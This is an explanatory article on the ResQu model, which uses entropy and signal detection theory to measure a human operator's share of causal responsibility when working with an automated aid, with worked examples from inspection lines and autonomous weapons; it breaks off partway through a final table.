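# Measuring the human share of responsibility in human–automation systems with information theory

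## Causal responsibility when a person works with an automated aid

An automated aid is a system that classifies a situation or recommends an action to a person. Examples include a fire alarm and a program that flags suspicious bank transfers for a clerk to review. The person makes the final decision, but the aid influences it, so the outcome depends on both. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018; final version 2020) introduced the ResQu model, a method for quantifying the person's part in the outcome.

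Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, imagine an extreme case from the debate over autonomous weapons. A person sits in a room with a light bulb and a button and is told to press the button every time the bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon. Horowitz and Scharre note that a human being has fired every shot, yet human control over the weapon is "far from meaningful". The person contributes little more than the physical press, because a wire from the bulb to the firing circuit would make the weapon fire at the same moments.

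For Horowitz and Scharre, the problem is that the button-presser acts without any information about the context or the consequences. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, likewise object to someone who presses "fire" on a computer's cue without awareness of what is going on. Horowitz and Scharre contrast the button-presser with a fighter pilot who shoots at a target beyond visual range. The pilot also depends on sensors and computers, but combines their output with what he or she knows about the weapon and the situation, and judges whether this particular shot is lawful and appropriate.

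Ignorance is probably not the only reason the button-presser bears little responsibility. With a full briefing and a live video feed, a presser who obeyed the instruction to press whenever the light went on would understand every shot but still change none of them. The ResQu model measures influence rather than understanding. Similar cases occur in real work. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines a dairy operator whose best policy was to obey the alert.

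### Four kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain, which Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* quotes in full, to show how many things "responsible" can mean. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He was also responsible for losing the ship, because he drank every night on the final voyage, though he held the winter storms responsible. Criminal and civil courts held him responsible, and he is morally responsible for many deaths.

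Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The captain had them before anything went wrong. Causal responsibility is a contribution to what actually happened, and things can have it as well as people, so the captain's excuse about the storms was at least an excuse of the right type. Legal responsibility, or liability, settles who must pay or face punishment. Moral responsibility makes a person a fit target for blame or praise. (Hart's own fourth sense was the mental capacity that moral responsibility presupposes; Douer and Meyer's list has moral responsibility in its place.)

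Any of these kinds of responsibility can occur without the others. Johnson's example is a driver who has a heart attack and runs a stop sign. Her failure to stop causes an accident, but she may deserve no blame for it. Under strict liability, a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe.

The ResQu model measures only causal responsibility. Its output is relevant to blame and liability, because psychologists and lawyers usually treat a causal contribution as a condition for both, but it is not enough to establish either. "Causal" also has a narrower meaning in the model than in everyday speech. For Johnson, a person who unknowingly presses a button that detonates a bomb is causally responsible for the damage, so the button-presser in the room would count as causing every shot. Douer and Meyer instead measure how much of what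 happens comes from the person and could not come from the machine alone, which for the button-presser is nothing. Both usages are reasonable, but a reader who confuses them will find some of the model's results absurd.

Lagnado and Gerstenberg describe causal responsibility as backward-looking, concerned with what an agent's action did to bring about an outcome, and role responsibility as forward-looking. The ResQu model also measures causal responsibility, but it estimates the average contribution a person will make over many future decisions. A designer needs this estimate when choosing between two systems.

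Courts can use shares of this kind when they apply comparative responsibility, a doctrine that divides responsibility for damage among the parties in proportion to what each contributed. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, contrast this doctrine with the general all-or-nothing rule in tort law. Under that rule, once the evidence makes an account more than 50 percent likely, the court treats it as certain and awards damages in full.

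### The responsibility gap

We normally blame whoever had control. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) named the situation in which nobody has enough control to deserve the blame. He starts with ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies in an operating manual what the machine will do under normal use, and so passes control to the operator. The operator is then responsible for the result if the machine behaves as specified, while the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw.

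Sometimes neither the operator nor the programmer of a machine may be responsible for what it does. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody would hold the technician responsible. In a second case, the vehicle steers itself, learns from experience which kinds of terrain are easy to cross, and again falls into a hole. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can argue that the algorithm was sound and that the fatal decision was based on data the vehicle gathered on Mars, when the programmer no longer controlled it. Matthias expected such cases to become more common as learning machines spread, and he thought traditional ways of assigning responsibility could not cover them.

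*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, rejects the premise that responsibility requires control at the moment of harm. Its counterexample is a driver with epilepsy who knows the risk, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. Few people would excuse her for having no control during the seizure, because she chose to drive. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, knowing the kinds of accident it can cause, is in much the same position. On this view, a responsibility gap can still arise when the consequences were unforeseeable, but not merely because the person lost control.

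That dispute concerns moral responsibility. Douer and Meyer use the phrase "responsibility gap" more modestly, to mean the difficulty of dividing causal responsibility between a person and an intelligent system. This is a measurement problem that could be solved without deciding who deserves blame. But the case of the driver with epilepsy points to a limit on any solution, because a measure of influence has to specify which decision it covers. A measure that covered only the steering in the last seconds would assign her no influence, since the decision that counts against her came earlier.

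The measurement problem reflects a practical worry that an operator's duties may not match the operator's influence. Douer and Meyer describe several ways this can happen. An organisation may make someone answerable for a process without granting the power to change it, which is called the responsibility–authority double bind. Or the operator may have the authority, but the automation is too opaque for them to use that authority to much effect.

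The least obvious case is an operator who has full authority but whose actions hardly change the likely outcome. For example, an inspector may be free to overrule a sorting machine that errs once in ten thousand items, while the inspector errs once in a hundred. A sensible inspector will almost never overrule the machine, so the items will be sorted much as they would have been without an inspector. A job description would not show this, because it depends on error rates. Douer and Meyer warn that in all of these situations, the law may still hold the operator fully responsible for a bad outcome.

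### Entropy and mutual information

To say how far an aid's output settles what a person does, one needs a unit of uncertainty, and information theory supplies it. The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the value x, and the sum runs over all possible values. A fair coin lands on each face with probability 0.5, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. A biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits, which is lower because its outcome is easier to predict. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

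Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(y) Σ p(x|y) log₂ p(x|y)

Suppose that someone tosses the fair coin behind a screen, and that a lamp gives an imperfect report of the result. It lights after 90 percent of heads and after 10 percent of tails. An observer who ignores the lamp faces 1 bit of uncertainty. To an observer who watches it, a lit lamp makes heads 90 percent likely and a dark lamp makes tails 90 percent likely, so either way the uncertainty is that of the biased coin, 0.47 bits. The difference is the mutual information:

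I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

The lamp removes a little over half of the uncertainty about the coin. The remaining uncertainty is quicker to calculate when the data come as a table of joint frequencies. The uncertainty about the coin and lamp together, H(X,Y), is 1.47 bits, and subtracting the lamp's entropy of 1 bit leaves the same 0.47 bits.

Mutual information measures association, not accuracy. A lamp that was wrong nine times in ten would carry the same 0.53 bits, because an observer could take each report to mean its opposite. These quantities are also averages over many rounds, and calculating them requires known probabilities. Douer and Meyer point out that a single past event gives only one value of each variable, which is not enough to compute an entropy.

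In the example of the room with the light bulb, let Y be the state of the bulb and X the person's response, and suppose that the bulb goes on in half of all rounds. The response has an entropy of 1 bit for an observer outside the room and 0 for anyone who can see the bulb. The ResQu measure uses this kind of comparison to calculate the human share of responsibility.

### Signal detection

The bulb in that example fully determines the response. Most aids make mistakes, and most people make different ones, so a person has to weigh the aid's output against their own judgment. Signal detection theory describes how well a detector, human or machine, separates a signal (a tumour, a fault, a target) from noise that resembles it. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) uses the simplest version of the theory, in which each item produces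 a reading on a single scale. Signals tend to produce higher readings than noise, and both sets of readings follow bell curves of equal width. The curves overlap, so some noise items score higher than some signals and no cutoff sorts every item correctly.

Two numbers characterise a detector. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. At d' = 0 the curves coincide and the detector can only guess. The response criterion, β, concerns willingness to answer "signal". Any given reading is more or less likely to come from a signal than from noise, and the detector answers "signal" when the ratio of those two likelihoods exceeds β. The best β depends on how common signals are and on what is at stake:

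β = [(1 − P) / P] × [(V_TN − V_FP) / (V_TP − V_FN)]

P is the proportion of signals. The numerator of the second bracket is the gain from treating a noise item correctly (a true negative, TN) instead of raising a false alarm (a false positive, FP). The denominator is the gain from catching a signal (a true positive, TP) instead of missing it (a false negative, FN). Rarer signals and larger penalties for false alarms both raise β.

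In their founding paper, Douer and Meyer use a signal rate of 20 percent and a payoff ratio of 2/3, which means that a mistake about a signal carries a penalty one and a half times as large as a mistake about noise. The best β is then 4 × 2/3, or 2.67. For a detector with d' = 2, with noise readings centred at −1 and signal readings at +1, the cutoff is ln β / d', or 0.49. The top row of the table shows the expected counts for 1,000 items, 200 of them signals. The other rows change one number at a time.

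| Detector | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d' = 2, β = 2.67 | 139 | 61 | 54 | 746 |
| d' = 2, β = 1 | 168 | 32 | 127 | 673 |
| d' = 3, β = 2.67 | 176 | 24 | 27 | 773 |

Lowering β to 1 catches 29 more signals but adds 73 false alarms, because the detector labels more events as signals without getting any better at telling signals from noise. Raising d' to 3 increases hits and reduces false alarms.

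Suppose the detector in the top row is an automated aid that reports to a person. It raises 193 alarms, of which 139 are correct, so an alarm raises the probability of a signal from 20 percent to 72 percent, while silence lowers it to under 8 percent. On average, the aid's report reduces the uncertainty about whether a signal is present from 0.72 to 0.48 bits. A person with independent evidence, such as a camera image when the aid relies on radar, can reduce it further. How much that evidence changes the decision depends largely on how the person's sensitivity (d') compares with the aid's. If it is far lower, a rational person will nearly always do what the aid recommends.

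## The human share of the outcome: definition

An operator who nearly always follows an automated aid's recommendations still contributes something, and the ResQu model is meant to measure how much. Douer and Meyer begin by combining two older ideas into a description of the work that person and machine do together.

### Four stages of shared work

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted system functions into four classes to help designers decide which to automate and how far: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and implementing that action. Within one system, each class can have a different level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. A smoke alarm automates the first two and leaves the others to whoever hears it, while a heat-activated sprinkler automates all four.

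This scheme shows who does what, but not how much each party's work affects the result. To measure that, Douer and Meyer drew on Conant's *Laws of Information which Govern Systems* (1976), which uses information theory to quantify how far the parts of a complex system depend on one another. Conant treats each variable as a source of messages about its own value, some of which other parts of the system receive. The calculations need only the probabilities of those values, so an analyst can apply them to an aid whose inner workings nobody understands.

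The combined model has variables for each stage. The automation's variables are labeled Y, the human's are labeled X, and the implemented action is Z. On a factory line where a camera-based aid and a human operator check items for defects, the variables might be as follows.

| Stage | Automation | Human | On the factory line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Y₁ … Yₘ | X₁ … Xₘ | Camera readings; what the operator sees and feels |
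| Analysing it | Yₐ | Xₐ | The probability of a defect, as each estimates it |
| Selecting an action | Yₛ | Xₛ | The aid's verdict; the operator's choice to reject or pass |
| Implementing it | Z | Z | The item goes into the bin or on to packing |

The subscripts 1 to m stand for the measurable properties of an item, such as its colour or weight. The operator and the aid may each have access to only some of them. Information can also pass between the two columns, usually because the operator sees the aid's output before choosing.

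Z depends on what the human and the automation select and on how the system combines their selections. A design may give the final decision to the human, to the automation, or to each in different situations. A car with automatic emergency braking normally follows the driver's inputs but overrides them when it detects an imminent crash.

### The formula and its limits

The human share is the fraction of the uncertainty about Z that remains when the automation's variables are known:

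Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

The denominator is the uncertainty of an observer who knows only how often each outcome occurs. The numerator is the uncertainty of an observer who also knows everything the automation measured, concluded and recommended. In the model, any uncertainty this second observer still has must come from the human.

Entropy is never negative, and extra knowledge cannot raise average uncertainty, so the share always lies between 0 and 1. (If the outcome never varies, both entropies are 0 and the share is undefined.) A share of 0 means that the automation's variables fully determine the outcome, as in the example of the light bulb and the button. A share of 1 means that the outcome is statistically independent of the automation, so knowing the aid's output does not help predict the outcome, but it does not mean that the human decided well.

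The formula becomes much simpler for an aid that gives a single verdict, Y, to an operator who has the final word. The implemented action is then whatever the operator selects, so the operator's choice, X, can stand in for Z:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z) = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

This version leaves out the aid's raw measurements and its estimate of the probabilities, which can raise the human share. Suppose the aid scores each item from 0 to 100 and labels it defective if the score is above 50, and the operator sees only this verdict. Items that score 95 are more likely to be defective than items that score 51, so an operator with any skill will reject them more often. Someone who knew the scores could therefore predict the operator's choices better than someone who knew only the verdicts, and the general formula would give a lower share. Douer and Meyer use the simpler version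 for aids of this kind, so they attribute to the operator everything that the verdict alone does not predict.

In the two-variable case, the human share is the complement of an established statistic, Theil's uncertainty coefficient:

U(X|Y) = I(X;Y) / H(X) = 1 − H(X|Y) / H(X)

Theil's coefficient is the proportion of the uncertainty about X that knowledge of Y removes. It is 0 when the two variables are unrelated and 1 when Y perfectly predicts X. Unlike an ordinary correlation coefficient, it works for unordered categories and nonlinear relationships. Douer and Meyer distinguish their measure from Theil's because theirs covers systems with many interdependent variables and measures the uncertainty that remains instead of the uncertainty removed.

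With only two variables, the human share is 1 minus Theil's uncertainty coefficient. The causal interpretation comes from the model of information flow, because the mutual information I(X;Y) is the same whether the aid influences the operator or the operator influences the aid.

### A worked example

Suppose that the aid on the factory line says "defect" for half of all items. The operator has the final word and departs from the aid in 10 percent of cases, whichever verdict it gives. Over 1,000 items, the expected counts are:

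| | Operator rejects | Operator passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid: "defect" | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Aid: "fine" | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The proportions match those of the coin and the lamp in the earlier example, so H(X) and H(Y) are again 1 bit each. The joint entropy comes from the four inner cells, which have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45:

H(X,Y) = 2 × (0.45 × 1.152) + 2 × (0.05 × 4.322) = 1.469 bits

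The human share is therefore (1.469 − 1) / 1, or about 47 percent. If the operator departs from the aid in only 1 percent of cases, the joint entropy falls to 1.081 bits and the share to about 8 percent.

An operator who changes only one decision in ten still gets almost half of the responsibility, because nobody can tell from the aid's output which decisions the operator will change. Suppose a clerk has a log of the aid's verdicts on 1,000 items and wants to record the operator's decisions as briefly as possible. The record has to show which 100 items the operator decided differently, and with the best possible code this takes about 469 bits on average. Without the aid's log, recording the decisions would take 1,000 bits.

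The share rises steeply when departures are rare and then levels off:

| Departures from the aid | Human share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 25% | 81% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 100% | 0% |

The bottom row describes an operator who reverses every verdict. Removing this operator would change what happens to every item, but the share is 0 because the aid's output still predicts each decision perfectly. Douer and Meyer explain a share of 0 by saying that the same outcomes would occur without the human, which is true for an operator who always obeys but not for this one. It would be more accurate to say that a fixed rule could replace the operator, in this case "do the opposite".

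The human share thus differs from the fraction of decisions that the human changed. It does not measure skill either, since an operator who departed from the aid at random in 10 percent of cases would also have a human share of 47 percent.

The share also depends on how often the aid gives each verdict. If the aid marks only 10 items in 1,000 as defective and the operator still departs from its verdict 10 percent of the time, the operator rejects 9 of those 10 items and 99 of the other 990. The human share is now about 95 percent, although the departure rate has not changed. The share is high because the aid flagged only 9 of the 108 items the operator rejects.

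The human share also depends on the operator's authority. Suppose the aid that labels half the items "defect" sends those items straight to the bin, so the operator can only reject more from among the items labeled "fine". The operator makes the same judgments as before, but only half of them can affect the outcome. The bin now receives 550 of every 1,000 items, H(Z|Y) is 0.235 bits, H(Z) is 0.993 bits, and the human share falls from 47 to 24 percent. This is why the general formula measures uncertainty about the implemented action, Z, rather than about the operator's choice.

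Douer and Meyer misprint the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X) in the paper that reports their laboratory experiments, and Douer and colleagues repeat the misprint in their dairy study. The correct numerator, given in the founding paper, is H(X,Y) − H(Y). The misprinted expression equals H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the aid that remains for someone who knows what the operator did.

The mistake is easy to miss because both versions give 47 percent in the first example, where H(X) and H(Y) are equal. If an operator ignores the aid completely and rejects one item in a hundred, however, the correct share is 1, while the misprinted formula gives about 12, and a share cannot exceed 1. The mistake is almost certainly a misprint, because the text below the formula in the laboratory paper lists H(Y) among the quantities needed, yet the printed formula does not contain it. The dairy result is unaffected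 because the best policy there was always to obey the alert, so H(X|Y) was 0.

### What the model assumes

The probabilities in the formula can come from a log of real decisions or from a theory of how an ideal operator would behave, so the operator need not be rational. The system must, however, be stationary and ergodic, meaning that the probabilities are stable over time and can be estimated from a long enough record.

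People who are learning a job or getting tired violate this assumption. Suppose the operator in the first example departs from the aid in 1 percent of cases in the morning and 19 percent in the afternoon. The human share is then 8 percent in the morning and 70 percent in the afternoon. An analyst who pooled the two halves of the day would find a departure rate of 10 percent and report a share of 47 percent, which is wrong for both halves and higher than the average of their shares, 39 percent.

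Douer and Meyer suggest limiting the calculation to stable periods, or repeating it at different times to see whether the result settles. In their laboratory experiments, they used only data collected after participants had finished learning the task.

The analyst must also know the probabilities, from the properties of the system or from observation. This is hardest when the operator rarely departs from the aid, because a small error then has a large effect on the share. If the analyst cannot tell from the records whether the operator departs in 1 or 2 percent of cases, the share could be 8 or 14 percent. Douer and Meyer recommend varying the inputs to see how much the result changes, and treating it with caution if the data are poor.

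The formula also assumes that there is no noise inside the combined system. Sensors may be inaccurate, but nothing random may happen between choosing an action and carrying it out. Otherwise, the formula counts the effects of chance as part of the human's share. If an operator obeyed every verdict but the mechanical arm that sorts the items did the wrong thing 5 percent of the time, the operator's calculated share would be 29 percent. An analyst who knows about the arm's faults can avoid this by recording them separately.

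Finally, the model has no variable for how long the operator has to decide, so two seconds and two minutes give the same result unless the operator's choices differ. Douer and Meyer propose that future versions include the rate at which information arrives and the limit on how much a person can process.

A later paper, *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, drops the assumption of stability and instead uses causation strength to model decisions in changing conditions. In its test case, human responsibility was sensitive to changes in the person's ability to detect signals, such as those caused by fatigue. The paper calls this danger a "Responsibility Cliff".

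### In the loop and on the loop

Debates about autonomous weapons often distinguish between a human "in the loop", who must authorise each attack, and a human "on the loop", who can stop an attack that will otherwise go ahead. Douer and Meyer found that the two arrangements can have the same human share, although many people regard the first as much stronger control. The model does not include time, which helps to explain this result.

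One example is a weapon that classifies each object it detects as a target or as noise. With the operator in the loop, the weapon attacks a supposed target only if the operator approves. With the operator on the loop, it attacks unless the operator aborts the attack. In both versions, the operator can also order an attack on something the weapon classified as noise.

The operator therefore makes the final decision on every object under both arrangements, which differ only in which choice requires the operator to act. If the operator would make the same choices under both, the table of verdicts and choices is the same, and so is the human share. Douer and Meyer conclude that the two forms of control do not always differ as much as people commonly think.

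The result is correct given its assumptions, which include that the operator considers every case in time and is not influenced by the default. A sleeping operator would prevent every attack when in the loop, but allow every attack on a supposed target when on the loop.

Even attentive people may behave differently when the machine's role changes. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with 400 participants, who had to detect signals with the help of automation. Participants tended to contribute less to the outcome when they only supervised the automation's decisions than when it gave them advice. An analyst can measure such a difference with the ResQu formula by using each group's actual choices, but would miss it by assuming that people behave the same way in both roles.

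## The share of a perfectly rational operator

A designer choosing between two aids that nobody has used yet has no log of real decisions to work from. For such cases, Douer and Meyer calculate theoretical responsibility, which is the human share for an imaginary operator who knows how accurate the aid is and always makes the choice with the highest expected payoff. The formula is still H(X|Y) / H(X), but they derive the table of verdicts and choices from signal detection theory instead of a log.

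The calculation describes a best case. The operator knows the aid's error rates but not which of its recommendations are wrong. The operator and the aid observe different properties of each item, such as its appearance and its radar echo, so their mistakes about items of the same kind are unrelated. The designer and the operator agree on how bad each kind of error is, at least to begin with. A given error is also equally bad for the operator whatever the aid recommended, which would not be true in a workplace where managers forgive a missed fault if no alarm sounded.

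### Two cutoffs

Before the aid gives its verdict, the operator knows only P, the proportion of signals. An alarm changes that probability by Bayes' rule:

P(signal | alarm) = P × h / [P × h + (1 − P) × f]

Here h is the aid's hit rate, the proportion of signals that set off an alarm, and f is its false-alarm rate, the proportion of noise items that do. When there is no alarm, the same rule applies with 1 − h and 1 − f in place of h and f.

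The operator then uses the updated probability instead of P to find the best response criterion. The payoffs stay the same and only the odds of a signal change, so the result is simple:

β after an alarm = β × f / h

β after silence = β × (1 − f) / (1 − h)

The β on the right-hand side is the best criterion for an operator working alone. With any useful aid, f is smaller than h, so an alarm lowers the criterion and silence raises it. The operator may therefore reject an item after an alarm but pass an identical-looking item after silence. Robinson and Sorkin described this strategy in 1985, and it became the standard account of how people should use an alarm.

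Each criterion corresponds to a cutoff of ln β / d' on the operator's own scale of readings. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives an example in which the aid and the operator both have a d' of 1 and a false alarm carries half the penalty of a miss. Working alone, the operator should use a cutoff of −0.69. With the aid, the cutoff should be −1.32 when there is an alert and 0.31 when there is none.

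The difference between the logarithms of the two criteria depends only on the quality of the aid. If misses carried a larger penalty, both cutoffs would move down by the same amount. The difference is zero for a useless aid and infinite for a perfect one, which the operator should never contradict. The distance between the cutoffs also depends on the operator's d', because the logarithms are divided by d' to get the cutoffs. An operator with poor eyesight should therefore move the cutoff much further in response to an alarm than one with good eyesight.

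### A case worked in full

The following case comes from the design of Douer and Meyer's laboratory experiments. An operator and an aid inspect items, 40 percent of which are defective. Each correct decision earns 1 point, rejecting an intact item loses 1 point, and passing a defective item loses 2. For an operator working alone, the best criterion is:

β = (0.6 / 0.4) × (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 1

The aid also uses a β of 1, so it is set to the same priorities as the operator, but it is much more sensitive, with a d' of 2.3 compared with the operator's 1.

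The aid catches 87.5 percent of defective items and raises a false alarm for 12.5 percent of intact ones. Out of 1,000 items, it therefore flags 350 of the 400 defective ones and 75 of the 600 intact ones. An alarm raises the probability that an item is defective from 40 to 82 percent, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 9 percent.

The operator's criterion is 0.125 / 0.875, or 0.143, after an alarm and 0.875 / 0.125, or 7, after silence. Because the operator's d' is 1, the cutoffs equal the natural logarithms of these criteria, −1.95 and +1.95.

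The operator's readings centre on −0.5 for intact items and +0.5 for defective ones. After an alarm, the operator passes an item only if its reading is below −1.95, which happens with 7.4 percent of intact items and 0.7 percent of defective ones. When there is no alarm, the operator rejects an item only if its reading is above +1.95, which happens with 7.4 percent of defective items and 0.7 percent of intact ones.

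These percentages are enough to fill in the joint table. For example, the operator passes 5.6 of the 75 intact items that the aid flagged and 2.5 of the 350 defective ones, a total of 8.1. The expected counts for 1,000 items are:

| | Operator rejects | Operator passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 416.9 | 8.1 | 425.0 |
| Silence | 7.5 | 567.5 | 575.0 |
| Total | 424.4 | 575.6 | 1,000 |

The four inner cells give a joint entropy, H(X,Y), of 1.0994 bits. The row totals give an H(Y) of 0.9837 bits, and the column totals give an H(X) of 0.9835 bits. The human share is therefore:

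(1.0994 − 0.9837) / 0.9835 = 0.118

Although the operator has full authority over every item, they depart from the aid in only 1.6 percent of cases, and their share of responsibility is about 12 percent.

The operator also adds little to the quality of the decisions. Of the 15.6 departures per 1,000 items, 9.3 correct a mistake by the aid and 6.3 introduce a new one. Someone who always obeyed the aid would earn an average of 700 points per 1,000 items, and the rational operator earns 707. The same operator would earn 260 working alone.

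The 12 percent share is that of an operator who uses the aid as well as possible, so a larger share would mean worse decisions. Douer and Meyer suggest using the model to test what happens when an operator misjudges the aid. Suppose the operator wrongly believes the aid's d' is only 1, the same as their own. The cutoffs would then be −0.81 and +0.81, so the operator would overrule the aid far more often. The human share would rise to 57 percent and the score would fall to 613, well below what the operator could score by always following the aid.

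Meyer and Kuchar found the same danger whenever the operator and the aid differ greatly in sensitivity. The best combination of the two is then only slightly better than the more sensitive one alone, and a small error in how much the operator trusts the aid can reduce performance by more than the combination improves it. When their sensitivities are similar, combining them helps more and such an error does less harm.

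Researchers also use the two-cutoff strategy as a benchmark for real people. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* sets out the calculation for *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants. Participants fell furthest short of the benchmark when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. In their own laboratory tests, Douer and Meyer compared people's actual shares of responsibility with the theoretical ones.

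### How sensitivity changes the share

Changing only the two sensitivities in the worked case gives very different shares:

| Operator's d' | Aid's d' | Departures from the aid | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.6% | 12% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 10% | 47% |
| 1 | 1 | 18% | 69% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 29% | 87% |

With either operator, a better aid lowers the human share. With either aid, a better operator raises it.

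In their founding paper, Douer and Meyer calculated the human share for a wider range of sensitivities, from 0.6 to 3. Their example was the weapon whose operator has the final decision, with a target rate of 20 percent and a β of about 2.7 for both the operator and the weapon.

Douer and Meyer's payoffs are odd for a weapon, because failing to attack a target counts as worse than attacking something else, which could be a civilian car. But they reached the same main conclusions when they varied the payoffs and the proportion of targets, provided that the operator and the weapon's designers agreed on both.

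The ratio of the two sensitivities mattered most:

| Weapon's d' compared with the operator's | Human share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Close to 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than twice as high | Below 20% |
| More than three times as high | Close to 0% |

For example, if the weapon has a d' of 2 and the operator has a d' of 1, the human share is just under 20 percent. If an upgrade raises the weapon's d' to 3, the share falls to about 2 percent, even though the operator's authority, skill and instructions haven't changed.

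The operator's share is larger when the operator and the aid are both poor detectors than when both are good, because a poor aid gives the operator little information. In the inspection task, the uncertainty about whether an item is defective is 0.97 bits. An aid with a d' of 2.3 removes 0.44 bits of this, while an aid with a d' of 1 removes only 0.10. An operator with a poor aid therefore has to rely mostly on their own judgment, even if that is also poor.

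Douer and Meyer point out that a designer often needs only a rough estimate of the ratio between the sensitivities. If the aid is clearly more than three times as sensitive as the operator, the share will be close to zero whatever the exact values. If the ratio is near 1, the share can be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent, so the designer also needs to know how good the operator and the aid are.

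### The two propositions

Douer and Meyer state the general pattern as two propositions. Proposition 1 is that the human share always falls as the aid's sensitivity increases and always rises as the operator's does.

To prove the part about the operator, Douer and Meyer hold the aid fixed. The probability of a signal after an alarm or after silence then stays the same, and so do the operator's two criteria. But each cutoff is the logarithm of its criterion, divided by the operator's d', so the cutoffs move closer together as d' rises. In the inspection task with the better aid, they move from ±1.95 to ±0.85 when the operator's d' rises from 1 to 2.3. The aid's verdict can change the operator's decision only when the reading falls between the two cutoffs. As that range narrows, they argue, the operator's choice depends less on the verdict, so H(X|Y) / H(X) rises.

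If the operator is held fixed while the aid improves, the aid's hit rate approaches 1 and its false-alarm rate approaches 0. An alarm then makes a signal almost certain, so the operator's cutoff after an alarm becomes so low that almost no reading falls below it. After silence, the cutoff becomes so high that almost no reading exceeds it. The operator's choices therefore become predictable from the aid's verdicts, and H(X|Y) approaches 0. The denominator, H(X), stays above 0 because the operator still rejects some items and passes others. It approaches the uncertainty about whether an item is a signal.

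Let R be the aid's sensitivity, d', divided by the operator's. Proposition 2 states that if both attach the same payoffs to each outcome, the human share approaches 0 as R grows without limit and approaches 1 as R approaches 0.

The proof uses a limit on how well two detectors can do together. Their combined sensitivity, d'(combined), is that of a single detector that would perform equally well. If they combine independent evidence in the best possible way, it is at least as high as that of the better detector, and it cannot exceed the square root of the sum of the squares:

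d'(aid) ≤ d'(combined) ≤ √[d'(aid)² + d'(operator)²]

The upper limit can also be written as d'(aid) × √(1 + 1/R²). As R grows, the square root approaches 1, so the combined sensitivity approaches that of the aid alone. The operator's evidence then adds almost nothing, so a rational operator follows the aid in almost every case. This makes H(X|Y), and therefore the human share, approach 0.

Even a modest difference in sensitivity leaves the weaker detector with little to add. For an aid with a d' of 2 and an operator with a d' of 1, the upper limit on combined sensitivity is 2.24. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that the pair can reach only about 2.06, because the aid reports yes or no without showing the operator how strong its evidence was. Two detectors that each have a d' of 1 gain more from being combined, reaching about 1.3.

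When the operator is far better than the aid, Douer and Meyer reverse the argument. The combined sensitivity approaches that of the operator alone, so the operator relies almost entirely on their own evidence. Douer and Meyer conclude that the operator's choices become independent of the aid's verdicts, which would make the human share 1. This conclusion does not hold in general, because an expert operator and a useful aid will often both be right and therefore agree.

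### When the aid has different priorities

The analysis so far assumes that the operator and the designers want the same thing. But designers may set an aid's criterion for different costs, or for a place where signals are more or less common. For example, a hospital that treats many cases of a disease might tune a diagnostic aid to its own patients and then pass it on to a clinic where the disease is rare.

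Douer and Meyer found that the human share can be much larger when the operator and the weapon use different criteria. When the weapon was three times as sensitive as the operator, the share was below 10 percent if their criteria were similar, and between 40 and 50 percent if one criterion was more than ten times as large as the other. The weapon was equally good at telling targets from noise in both cases.

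The effect was even stronger when the weapon was only one and a half times as sensitive as the operator and both had fairly low sensitivity. When the operator was three times as sensitive as the weapon, the difference in criteria hardly mattered, because the operator made little use of the weapon's classifications.

A rational operator relies less on an aid with different priorities, and the inspection task shows why. Douer and Meyer also calculated the human share for an aid with the same d' of 2.3 but a β of 0.03. This aid raises an alarm even when its reading is 30 times more likely to come from an intact item than from a defective one. That criterion would suit a designer for whom a mistake about a defective item costs 50 times as much as a mistake about an intact one, but for this operator it costs only one and a half times as much.

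The aid now misses almost no defects, but it flags 786 of every 1,000 items, and only about half of those are defective. Over 99 percent of the unflagged items are intact, so the operator can still rely on the aid for these and passes virtually all of them. The alarms are much less useful, so the operator has to sort the flagged items with their own weaker judgment, and passes 274 of them. The human share is 73 percent, compared with 12 percent with an aid set to the operator's priorities.

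The expected scores per 1,000 items show what the operator gains by discounting the alarms:

| | Aid with β = 1 | Aid with β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
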